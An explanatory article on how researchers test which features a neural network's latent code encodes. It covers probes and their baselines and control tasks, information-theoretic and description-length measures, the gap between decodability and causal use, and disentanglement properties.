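# How to test which features a learned latent code encodes: probes, disentanglement metrics, traversals and interventions on units

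## What it means for a latent code to encode a feature

A latent code is the vector that a trained neural network computes from an input at a chosen layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the network as an encoder, which maps the input to the code, followed by a decoder, which maps the code to the output. A language model can be split this way at any layer, and the decoder is then all the layers above it.

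Each coordinate of the code is a unit. A feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of an object or the tense of a sentence. Researchers want to know which features the units carry and whether the rest of the network uses them. The word "feature" is also used for parts of the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activations, and people who work with sparse autoencoders often call the units themselves features. This usage can imply that a unit corresponds to some property of the input before anyone has tested whether it does, so it helps to use separate words for the unit and the property.

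### A data set with known factors

Testing is easiest when a program generated the inputs from known feature values, because the experimenter then knows the true value of each of these features for every input. Such a feature is called a factor. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built the *dSprites* dataset for this purpose. Each image is black and white, measures 64 × 64 pixels, and shows one white square, ellipse or heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

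Five numbers, or factors, determine all 4,096 pixels of an image, so a code of five units could represent the image completely with one factor per unit. A trained network won't necessarily use that arrangement. It might instead store the horizontal position x and the vertical position y as a sum and a difference, with u₁ = x + y and u₂ = x − y. We can then compute x from both units as (u₁ + u₂)/2, but neither unit alone equals x.

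Factor labels can also include information that the image doesn't show, because they record how a program made it. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse after a half turn. When *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) plotted units against factors for its best models, the rotation units had four peaks for squares and two for ellipses. Such a unit matches the rotation label badly, even though the encoder has lost no visible information.

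### Plain, variational and sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, such as an image. The encoder turns the image into a code, the decoder turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the two images. When the code is much smaller than the image, it can keep only the information that matters most for reconstructing the image. Training uses no labels for features such as shape or position, so nobody knows beforehand which unit will encode which feature.

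The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise. For each unit its encoder outputs a mean and a variance, which together define a bell curve, the approximate posterior q(z|x), and during training the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. There is also a fixed reference distribution, the prior p(z), usually a standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) for each unit independently. Training maximises

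E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes any departure of the posterior from the prior. A plain VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE sets it higher, which increases the penalty on information in the code. If a unit doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset its penalty, its posterior returns to the prior for every image. One VAE in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) had 16 units but used only 8 after training on handwritten digits, and setting the unused units to zero did not change the output digits. Researchers usually take the posterior mean as the code, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

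Raising β is meant to make each unit encode one factor, but the objective does not guarantee this. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any prior with independent units, there are infinitely many ways to mix the units so that every new unit depends on all the old ones while the distribution of images stays the same. Images alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a code with one factor per unit from these mixed codes, which is one reason to test codes after training.

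A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as its input the activations of another network, say the few thousand numbers at one layer of a language model. Where a VAE squeezes, an SAE spreads out: its code has several times as many units as the vector it reconstructs, but only a few of them are active at once. The motive is that single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and a wide code might give each thing a unit to itself. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

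‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the activation vector, z the sparse code, D the decoder and λ the price of activity. The penalty is on the sum of the units' absolute values, because a penalty on the number of active units has a slope of zero almost everywhere and gives training nothing to follow. Designers also fix the length of each decoder column. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every value in z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Another variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Since the decoder of an SAE returns activations, the output worth watching in a test is usually that of the language model they came from.

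### Entropy and mutual information

How much does a code carry about a feature? Information theory has a measure for this. The entropy of a feature F,

H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f),

is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. Take only the squares and hearts of dSprites, in equal numbers. The entropy of shape is then 1 bit: one yes-or-no answer settles it. The mutual information between the feature and the code Z,

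I(F; Z) = H(F) − H(F|Z),

is the part of that uncertainty which knowing the code removes. A unit that is positive for every square and negative for every heart carries the whole bit. If its sign is right only 90% of the time, for both shapes alike, then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the sign carries 0.53. If the sign is a coin toss it carries nothing. (In the full data set shape is worth 1.58 bits, horizontal position 5, and all the factors together about 19.5.)

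Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Suppose two units are each +1 or −1 at random, but always have the same sign for squares and opposite signs for hearts. Either unit alone carries 0 bits about shape and the pair carries the full bit, but no weighted sum of the two separates squares from hearts. A code that copied the pixels would carry as much information about every factor as the image does, which would teach us nothing about the network. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the map from code to property to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions or the value of a single coordinate, so whether a feature is decodable depends on the class.

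### Three relations and three claims

An experimenter can examine three relations. The first is how the code depends on the input. The experimenter might slide a heart across the image with all else fixed and record which units change. Some scores for disentanglement (roughly, one factor per unit) work this way. The second is how well the code predicts the feature. The experimenter leaves the network unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to predict the feature from the code, with controls to check that the probe's accuracy isn't due only to its own capacity to learn the task. The third is how the output depends on the code. The experimenter might change a unit of a VAE and decode the picture, which is called a latent traversal, or overwrite a neuron in a language model and see which word comes next.

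People often conflate three claims they draw from such experiments: that the feature is decodable, that it sits in a particular unit, and that the network uses it. In the sum-and-difference code above, a linear probe recovers x perfectly and the decoder needs both units to put the heart in the right place, so x is decodable and used, but it sits in no single unit. If we add a third unit that equals x exactly and give it a weight of zero everywhere in the decoder, then x does sit in a single unit, but the picture does not depend on that unit.

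Varying the input shows which units respond to a factor, and a probe trained on a single unit shows whether that unit suffices to predict it. Both tests help locate a feature, but they don't involve the decoder, so showing that the feature is used requires changing the code. A network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews illustrates the difference between location and use. Researchers found that the value of one of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. Li and colleagues treat this neuron as a prime example of a feature in one unit, but add in a footnote that a later paper questioned its role in the network's own predictions, with unclear results.

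Neuroscientists faced this problem first. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from large parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how the person will categorise it. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If editing a component changes the output, the component matters, but the result may still fit several accounts of what it does.

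### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a component of a model represents a property, and attaches a test to each. The component must bear information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the component must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

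A probe tests whether the code contains information about the feature. Its average error on held-out data, measured as cross-entropy, is at least as large as H(F|Z), the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the code is known. A low error therefore guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the code and the feature. The information may still be present when the error is high, since a better probe might exist.

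To test whether a system uses information about a property, Harding asks for an ablation, an edit that makes probes for that property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse "in an expected way", the system was using the information. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit removes the subject's grammatical number and the split becomes 50–50, that is evidence of use. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not, even if the model now does worse at its task, because it still favors the singular verb as strongly as before.

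The clause about other properties is the hardest to satisfy. An edit aimed at grammatical number might also damage what the code carries about which noun goes with which verb, and the model would then fail for that reason. An edit can also remove too little, if it erases the information in the form one probe reads while later layers read it in another form. Strictly, the condition has to hold for every plausible probe and every other property, which no experiment can check. Harding accepts this and treats the evidence as a matter of degree, strengthened by training several probes, controlling for the properties that a rival explanation would need, and comparing the results with random edits of the same size.

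To test for misrepresentation, we correct a feature in the code instead of removing it. Suppose BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that its code represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can test this by shifting the code until the probes classify the word as a noun, again holding other properties steady. If the model then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the suggestion. Misrepresentation differs from absence, because a code that carried no information about parts of speech could not be wrong about them in this sense.

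The information criterion corresponds to the claim that a feature is decodable, and the use criterion corresponds to the claim that the feature is used. None of the criteria requires the component to be a single unit, so an experimenter who wants to test whether a feature is encoded in a single unit has to choose that unit as the component.

### Decodable and unused

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate code, or token, for each patch, plus one token for the whole image, which it uses to produce the answer. In the final layers, a linear probe predicted the total count from the token of a single object with over 90% accuracy.

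Huang and Chang then ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one removed, and copied tokens between the runs. In the final layers, copying object tokens left the answer unchanged, while copying the whole-image token changed it. The architecture guarantees this at the very last layer, because an object's token can't affect the answer once attention has finished. More surprisingly, object tokens in the middle layers affected the answer even though the probes could decode little about the count from them. Copying the token of an object present in both images changed the answer from 1 to 2. They saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, all from one small artificial task.

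A network can keep information it has no use for because some of what comes in with the input is never discarded. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe still distinguished past from present with 82% accuracy in the simplest model, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a related experiment, probes reached only 60 to 63% accuracy on models that started with random vectors.

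Larger language models also show the gap, to varying degrees. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the parent of a concept was often decodable from Qwen3 14B, but the directions found there only weakly controlled the words it predicted. Two Llama models did fairly well on both decoding and control. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences generated by a process with hidden states. A probe on OLMo-2-1B recovered the correct belief about the hidden state, but even replacing the entire activation vector failed to steer the output. When a full replacement has no effect, the problem is where the edit was made, so the result is little evidence about that feature in particular.

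Finding no effect can also mislead. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, and erasing the directions that carried it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random block. They conclude that the network does not use depth for its predictions, but their further edits inside the attention computation showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that, after an erasure, a redundant copy or another pathway may keep the behaviour intact.

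## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy shows

A probing experiment involves two models and two data sets. The network under study learns its own task from the first data set. The probe then learns to predict a feature from the network's latent code, using a second data set in which every input is labeled for that feature. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the probe's accuracy depends on all four. High accuracy can therefore come from the probe or its training data, and much of the work in a good experiment is ruling that out.

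### From a frozen model to an accuracy

Much of the argument about probes concerns an experiment in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the codes of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose 1,024-unit vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. There were 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In an experiment like this, the researcher freezes the model so that training the probe can't change it, then runs every sentence through the model and stores each word's vector at the chosen layer. Hewitt and Liang had 39,832 training sentences with about 950,000 words, all tagged by hand.

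A linear probe computes one score per tag from the code z and turns the scores into probabilities:

q(f|z) = softmax(Az + b).

The matrix A has a row for each tag and a column for each unit, here 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights, and b adds one offset per tag. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. Training adjusts A and b, and nothing else, to minimise the cross-entropy

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(fᵢ|zᵢ),

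the average penalty for giving the true tag fᵢ a low probability. (Some researchers later rank the units by their weights in A, or use its rows to erase the feature from the code.) For a feature with continuous values, such as horizontal position, the probe is a regression and the usual score is R², the share of the feature's variance that the predictions account for.

A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between the code and the prediction, for example q(f|z) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁z)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. With 1,000 hidden neurons, this probe has over a million weights. It can find features that no weighted sum of units can predict, but it can also memorise far more training examples than a linear probe can.

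The researcher measures accuracy on inputs held out from training, but a random split is often not enough. If "walked" occurs on both sides of the split, a probe for tense can learn to label the vector for "walked" as past without finding anything that past-tense verbs have in common. Ravichander and colleagues therefore split their data by word, so that no verb from the tense probe's training set was a target in its test set. Similarly, after a random split of the dSprites images, almost every test image has a neighbour in the training set that differs by one step of position or rotation, so holding out whole ranges of factor combinations is safer.

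### Comparing with guesses, inputs and untrained encoders

Belinkov asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% would be high or low for a probe, and we can't tell without something to compare it with.

A probe should at least beat a classifier that ignores the code and always gives the most common label. In *Latent Verse*, which presents a software tool for testing codes, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) probed codes of electrocardiograms and of heart scans for pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Few of the patients had it, so every probe reached a high accuracy, as a constant answer of "healthy" would have. A better measure here is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 however rare the condition is. By this measure, the heart scans seemed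 to carry more information about the condition than the electrocardiograms.

It also helps to train a probe on the raw input, or on the simplest encoding of it, and compare the accuracies, because a feature may be easy to predict before the network processes the input. For example, ELMo's bottom layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe on that layer and got 93.7% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 97.5% one layer up. So most of the accuracy comes from knowing which word it is, and the sentence around it adds 3.8 points. A separate model trained to predict the feature directly from the input gives a rough estimate of the best accuracy to expect.

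An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the real one but random weights. These weights scramble the input but usually don't destroy it, so a probe can often undo enough of the scrambling to do well. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network of the same type, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. This baseline was not entirely untrained, because the word vectors came from the trained model.

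On some tasks, a probe is almost perfectly accurate even when the encoder is untrained. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that record the path of a charged particle through gas as a cloud of points. One of their encoders was a PointNet, which applies the same small network to every point and keeps the largest value of each unit, giving a code of 512 units. One task was to tell apart protons of two energies and alpha particles. A linear probe on a PointNet with random weights scored 99.8%, compared with 54% for always guessing the most common class. Training the encoder could add almost nothing to that score, so anyone who tested only the trained encoder would have credited training with accuracy that came from the architecture.

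Wheeler and colleagues used linear probes to make 16 comparisons between guessing, a random encoder and a trained encoder. In all of them, macro-F1 rose more from guessing to the random encoder than from the random encoder to the trained one. This result depends on the choice of macro-F1, which averages a score over the classes and so heavily penalizes a constant guess. When the task was to distinguish events with three particle tracks from events with four, the random convolutional encoder raised macro-F1 from 0.34 to 0.51 but accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.1%. Training then raised accuracy to 63% or 64%, so most of the gain in accuracy for this encoder and task came from training.

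An untrained encoder differs from the trained one in many ways, so the gap between their probe results doesn't show what training changed. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) narrow this down by copying one property of the trained weights onto random ones. They trained probes to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image-recognition networks. Copying the singular vectors of the trained weights (the directions along which a layer stretches or shrinks its input) improved the reconstruction in 11 of 13 models. Copying the amounts of stretching tended to make it worse.

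Even when a probe predicts a feature better from a trained encoder than from an untrained one, the encoder's task may not be the reason. Ravichander and colleagues' models that had seen only past-tense sentences still encoded tense, and they found the same for two other features. When they trained models only on sentences with singular subjects, probes predicted the subject's number with 76% to 80% accuracy, compared with 77% to 82% for models trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences. For the number of the object, the ranges were 72% to 75% and 73% to 76%. The restricted models also did about as well as the others at their task on the restricted sentences, which confirms that the feature was no help there. In a further experiment with artificial data, the models encoded a feature well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Retraining a network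 on data where the feature is useless takes a lot of compute, but it tests whether the feature is in the code because the task calls for it, which a comparison with an untrained encoder can't do.

### Control tasks and probe selectivity

Unlike all these baselines, which change the code or the network, Hewitt and Liang's control task changes only the labels. It gives each distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the tags really are. If "dog" draws "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus is labelled an adverb, whatever the sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe can only identify the word from its vector and remember the tag for it. For words that weren't in its training data, it has to guess.

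Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer had 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the control task, where it was trained to predict random tags, so its selectivity is 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons had 97.3% and 92.8% accuracy, so its selectivity is 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones.

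| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The bottom rows show that probes were far larger than they needed to be. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 lowered accuracy on real tags by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. For the probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

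The larger probe also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe mostly avoided. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and combined them. If they are right, a flexible probe constructs some of the categories it predicts.

But the most selective probe may miss some of the information in a representation. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict, for each word, which other word in the sentence it depends on grammatically. The simplest, a bilinear probe, was right 89.0% of the time, with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time but slightly more often than that on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, the bilinear probe was right 91.0% of the time,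 the probe with one hidden layer 90.5%, and a probe with two hidden layers 92.8%. ELMo therefore probably encodes some information about sentence structure in a form that the bilinear probe can't extract.

Selectivity also changes from layer to layer. A probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores well partly because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity just because words are harder to identify from it, even if it encodes the same information about grammar, so selectivity is better suited to comparing probes on one code than to ranking codes.

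A control task only detects the shortcut it was designed for. With parts of speech, the obvious shortcut is memorising words, but other data allow different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on states from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs.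 On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored 24%, the same as knowing only the position would give, while the real probes reached 100%.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that random labels are unrelated to the code, so that all accuracy on them must come from the probe. The control task requires word identity, which the code contains. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on both the code and the probe, as accuracy on real tags does. The paper tested a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model itself. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

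### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex, rather than choosing a small one to avoid memorisation. They use a probe to estimate the mutual information between code and feature. If the probe's held-out cross-entropy is L bits, the mutual information is at least H(F) − L bits, so a better probe gives a tighter estimate. They therefore reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a code that contains the structure and a probe that has learned the task, because learning to predict the feature from the code is how one finds out that the information is there.

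They then showed that the quantity has a flaw. Let X be the input and Z the code that the encoder computes from it. We can write the information that X and Z together carry about a feature F in two ways:

I(F; X) + I(F; Z|X) = I(F; Z) + I(F; X|Z).

The second term on the left is zero because X determines Z, so Z adds no information about F once X is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; X). This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that an encoder can lose information about a feature but can't add any.

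Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a language model never gives two sentences exactly the same codes, its codes carry exactly as much information about any feature as the sentence does, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. This condition is easy to meet. As they note, even random vectors would practically never coincide. A perfect probe would therefore find the same amount of information in BERT's codes, an untrained network's codes and the plain text, and that amount would be a property of English rather than of BERT. They conclude that, in a certain sense, probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and that researchers need to define how easily a feature can be extracted.

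Pimentel and colleagues did keep a comparison of a different kind. A control function c throws away part of the code, for instance everything except which word it belongs to, and the gain

G = I(F; Z) − I(F; c(Z))

is the information that the discarded part contributed. They estimated it for BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's codes gave a higher estimate than the words alone in only five of the languages. For grammatical dependencies they did so in all of them, but by at most 12%. The gain itself can't be negative, but the estimate can, since it is the difference between two imperfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues infer that words are seldom ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes it a poor feature for probing contextual codes.

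Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a rich code and a probe that learns the task. They also showed that control tasks and control functions have the same error terms, apart from terms that don't affect the choice of probe, and that the two criteria largely agree in practice.

### Usable information

One reply to the data-processing argument is to measure only the information that a limited reader can extract. Choose a family V of probes, say all linear ones. The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the code lowers the best cross-entropy that a member of the family can reach:

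I_V(Z → F) = min E[−log q(F)] − min E[−log q(F|Z)],

where both minima run over the probes q in V, and those in the first term don't see the code. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. In the earlier example, the signs of two units agree for squares and differ for hearts, and a linear probe cannot predict shape from them. If another layer multiplies the two units, the product is +1 for squares and −1 for hearts, so a linear probe can predict shape perfectly from it. The mutual information stays at one bit, but the information usable by a linear probe rises from zero to one bit. Much of what networks do to their inputs is of this kind, which is why a linear probe can reveal changes that a perfect probe would miss.

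Every result is relative to a family of probes, which the experimenter has to choose. One argument for a linear family is that the next layer of a network usually begins with weighted sums of the current units, so that layer can also easily use any feature a linear probe can read. Spiridonov and colleagues, who describe their own measure as close to V-information, tested how much the choice affected their results by starting with a linear probe and adding hidden layers of increasing width. Where a layer compressed its input, wider probes kept recovering more information, so the amount measured depended heavily on the probe. But the sign of the difference between trained and untrained encoders was the same for the linear and the widest probe in 18 of 20 cases.

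### Description length

Voita and Titov responded by also measuring the effort a probe takes to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the codes z₁, …, zₙ, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability q to the true label, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the message also needs enough bits for him to reconstruct it. The total number of bits is the description length of the labels given the codes.

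The online version pays for the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first block of labels at full price, log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then both train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ qᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where qᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov used eleven cut-off points, from 0.1% of the data to all of it.

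Suppose Alice has 1,000 binary labels to send, and the first 100 take one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every later label a probability of 0.9, each later label takes 0.15 bits, and the whole message takes about 237 bits. With another latent code, the probe might still be at chance after 100 labels and reach 0.9 only after 500. That message takes 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the feature is much easier to learn from the first latent code.

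The variational version pays for the probe directly. It treats the probe's weights as uncertain and charges for how far their distribution β departs from a prior α agreed in advance:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ q(fᵢ|zᵢ)].

Weights that need little precision take little information to describe, and training can remove neurons that improve the probe's accuracy too little to justify the information they require. A VAE makes the same tradeoff between accuracy and information for its latent code.

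Voita and Titov tested both versions of description length on Hewitt and Liang's task. On ELMo's bottom layer, the ordinary probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. The online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the layer above, it needed 515 for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. The variational probes started with 1,000 neurons, or the equivalent, in each hidden layer. At the second and third layers of the probe, they kept between 33 and 75 neurons after training on real tags and between 137 and 481 after training on random tags. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on the bottom layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

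Description length also separates trained encoders from untrained ones. In a second set of experiments, a probe for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, respectively. Researchers had previously exposed such differences by shrinking the probe or its training set until the baseline failed. Voita and Titov point out that both methods indirectly measured the effort needed to reach a given accuracy, and that description length includes this effort without hand-tuning.

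As Belinkov notes, the description length still depends on the type of probe and on both data sets. It also grows with the number of labels, so it is informative mainly when compared with others measured on the same data.

### Increasing the probe's capacity in steps

Another way to deal with capacity is to report results for a range of probes. The tool by Alafrange and colleagues trains a series of probes, from a linear one to a five-layer network. They tested it on artificial codes of 64 units with ten possible labels, so guessing is right about 10% of the time. When they encoded the label linearly, the linear probe was right every time. When the label depended on interactions between units, the linear probe was right 11% of the time and the five-layer probe 44%. When the code contained no information about the label, every probe stayed near chance.

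A linear probe alone would have given much the same result in the last two cases. The series of probes distinguishes them, but it doesn't show how much information the interacting units carry. Accuracy may have stopped at 44% because 5,000 examples were too few to learn the rule, and a larger probe might do better or overfit. Running the control task at each step also helps, because rising accuracy on random labels would show that the probe is using its extra capacity to memorise.

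### Skin-lesion codes that a probe can read and distances can't

Software other than trained probes also reads codes, often without any training on the feature in question. For example, a clinic might want a warning when an image is unlike those its network was trained on, and a common method is to measure how far the image's code lies from the training codes. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, used networks that classify skin lesions to test whether such scores could separate two public collections of images, one that had supplied the labelled training data and another that includes smartphone photographs.

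The 13 networks had 16-unit codes and were trained with a penalty for codes that reveal which collection an image came from, but the penalty didn't remove that information. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine recovered the collection with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, and a random forest with 0.80 to 0.82. Five distance scores on the same codes averaged 0.40 to 0.42, and three other scores, which used the classifier's outputs or a density estimate, averaged 0.39 to 0.45, all worse than guessing. In every network, the typical image from the second collection lay closer to the training classes than the typical test image from the first, so a warning based on distance would have ranked the unfamiliar images as more familiar.

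The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples from both collections, while the distance scores were based only on the original training images. A probe can also give more weight to the few directions in which the collections differ, while a distance combines all 16 units. The distance scores still carried some information, since reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.41 gives 0.59, but one would need labels from the second collection to know to reverse it. Tran had no matching network trained without the penalty, so the study can't show that the penalty caused the failure. It does give a practical reason to name the method used to read the code whenever one calls a feature decodable.

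### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, could not predict the feature from this code. It doesn't put an upper limit on how much information the code contains about the feature. When a probe does no better than guessing, its loss L is about H(F), so the guaranteed minimum of H(F) − L bits is about zero.

A probe may fail because of its form, as the linear probe did on interacting units. Training a nonlinear probe on the same code tests for this. *Refit the Probe* made this check on small sequence models trained on different targets. For one kind of model, the linear probe scored 0.96 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.97. For the other kind, the scores were 0.56 and 0.53, so the low linear score was not due to the restriction to linear probes. The high scores on the first kind of model show that the method works when the code contains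 the feature. The slight drop from 0.56 to 0.53 illustrates that more capacity can also hurt when the probe has little to learn from.

A probe may also fail because the image doesn't determine the label. A dSprites square, for example, looks the same after every quarter turn, so no probe can recover which one was made. A model trained directly on the images would fail too, so it is worth training one before concluding anything about the encoder. If that model succeeds where several kinds of probe have failed despite having enough data, it is reasonable to say that the encoder has dropped the feature or made it very hard to extract.

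The data-processing inequality also applies to the decoder. If the decoder receives only the code, its output can't contain more information about the input's features than the code does. So if a VAE reconstructs each heart in its original position, its code must contain that position, even if no probe has detected it. In a language model, the inequality applies to the codes of all the tokens at a layer together, so a probe on one token may fail because the information is in another token's code.

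## Scoring how factors are spread over the units: disentanglement metrics

A probe on the whole code can show that a factor is decodable, but not which units carry it. For a VAE with ten units trained on dSprites, which has five factors, an experimenter could train one probe for each pair of unit and factor to get a table of 50 accuracies. Disentanglement metrics reduce such a table, or similar measurements, to one or a few numbers. Researchers rank models by these numbers, but two common metrics can score the same code very differently because they measure different properties of it.

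### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) distinguishes three properties of a code. In a modular code, each unit carries information about at most one factor. In a compact code, only one or a few units carry information about each factor. In an explicit code, a simple function of the units, such as a weighted sum, recovers the value of every factor. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently proposed nearly the same three properties and called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which give their metric, DCI, its name.

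A code can have one of these properties without the others. The sum-and-difference code for position, u₁ = x + y and u₂ = x − y, is explicit but neither modular nor compact. A single unit that stores 2A + B, where A and B are binary factors, has the value 0, 1, 2 or 3. This code is compact, since each factor is stored in one unit, but it isn't modular. It is explicit only for A, because a threshold between 1 and 2 separates A = 0 from A = 1. B equals 1 when the unit's value is 1 or 3, and no single threshold separates those values from 0 and 2.

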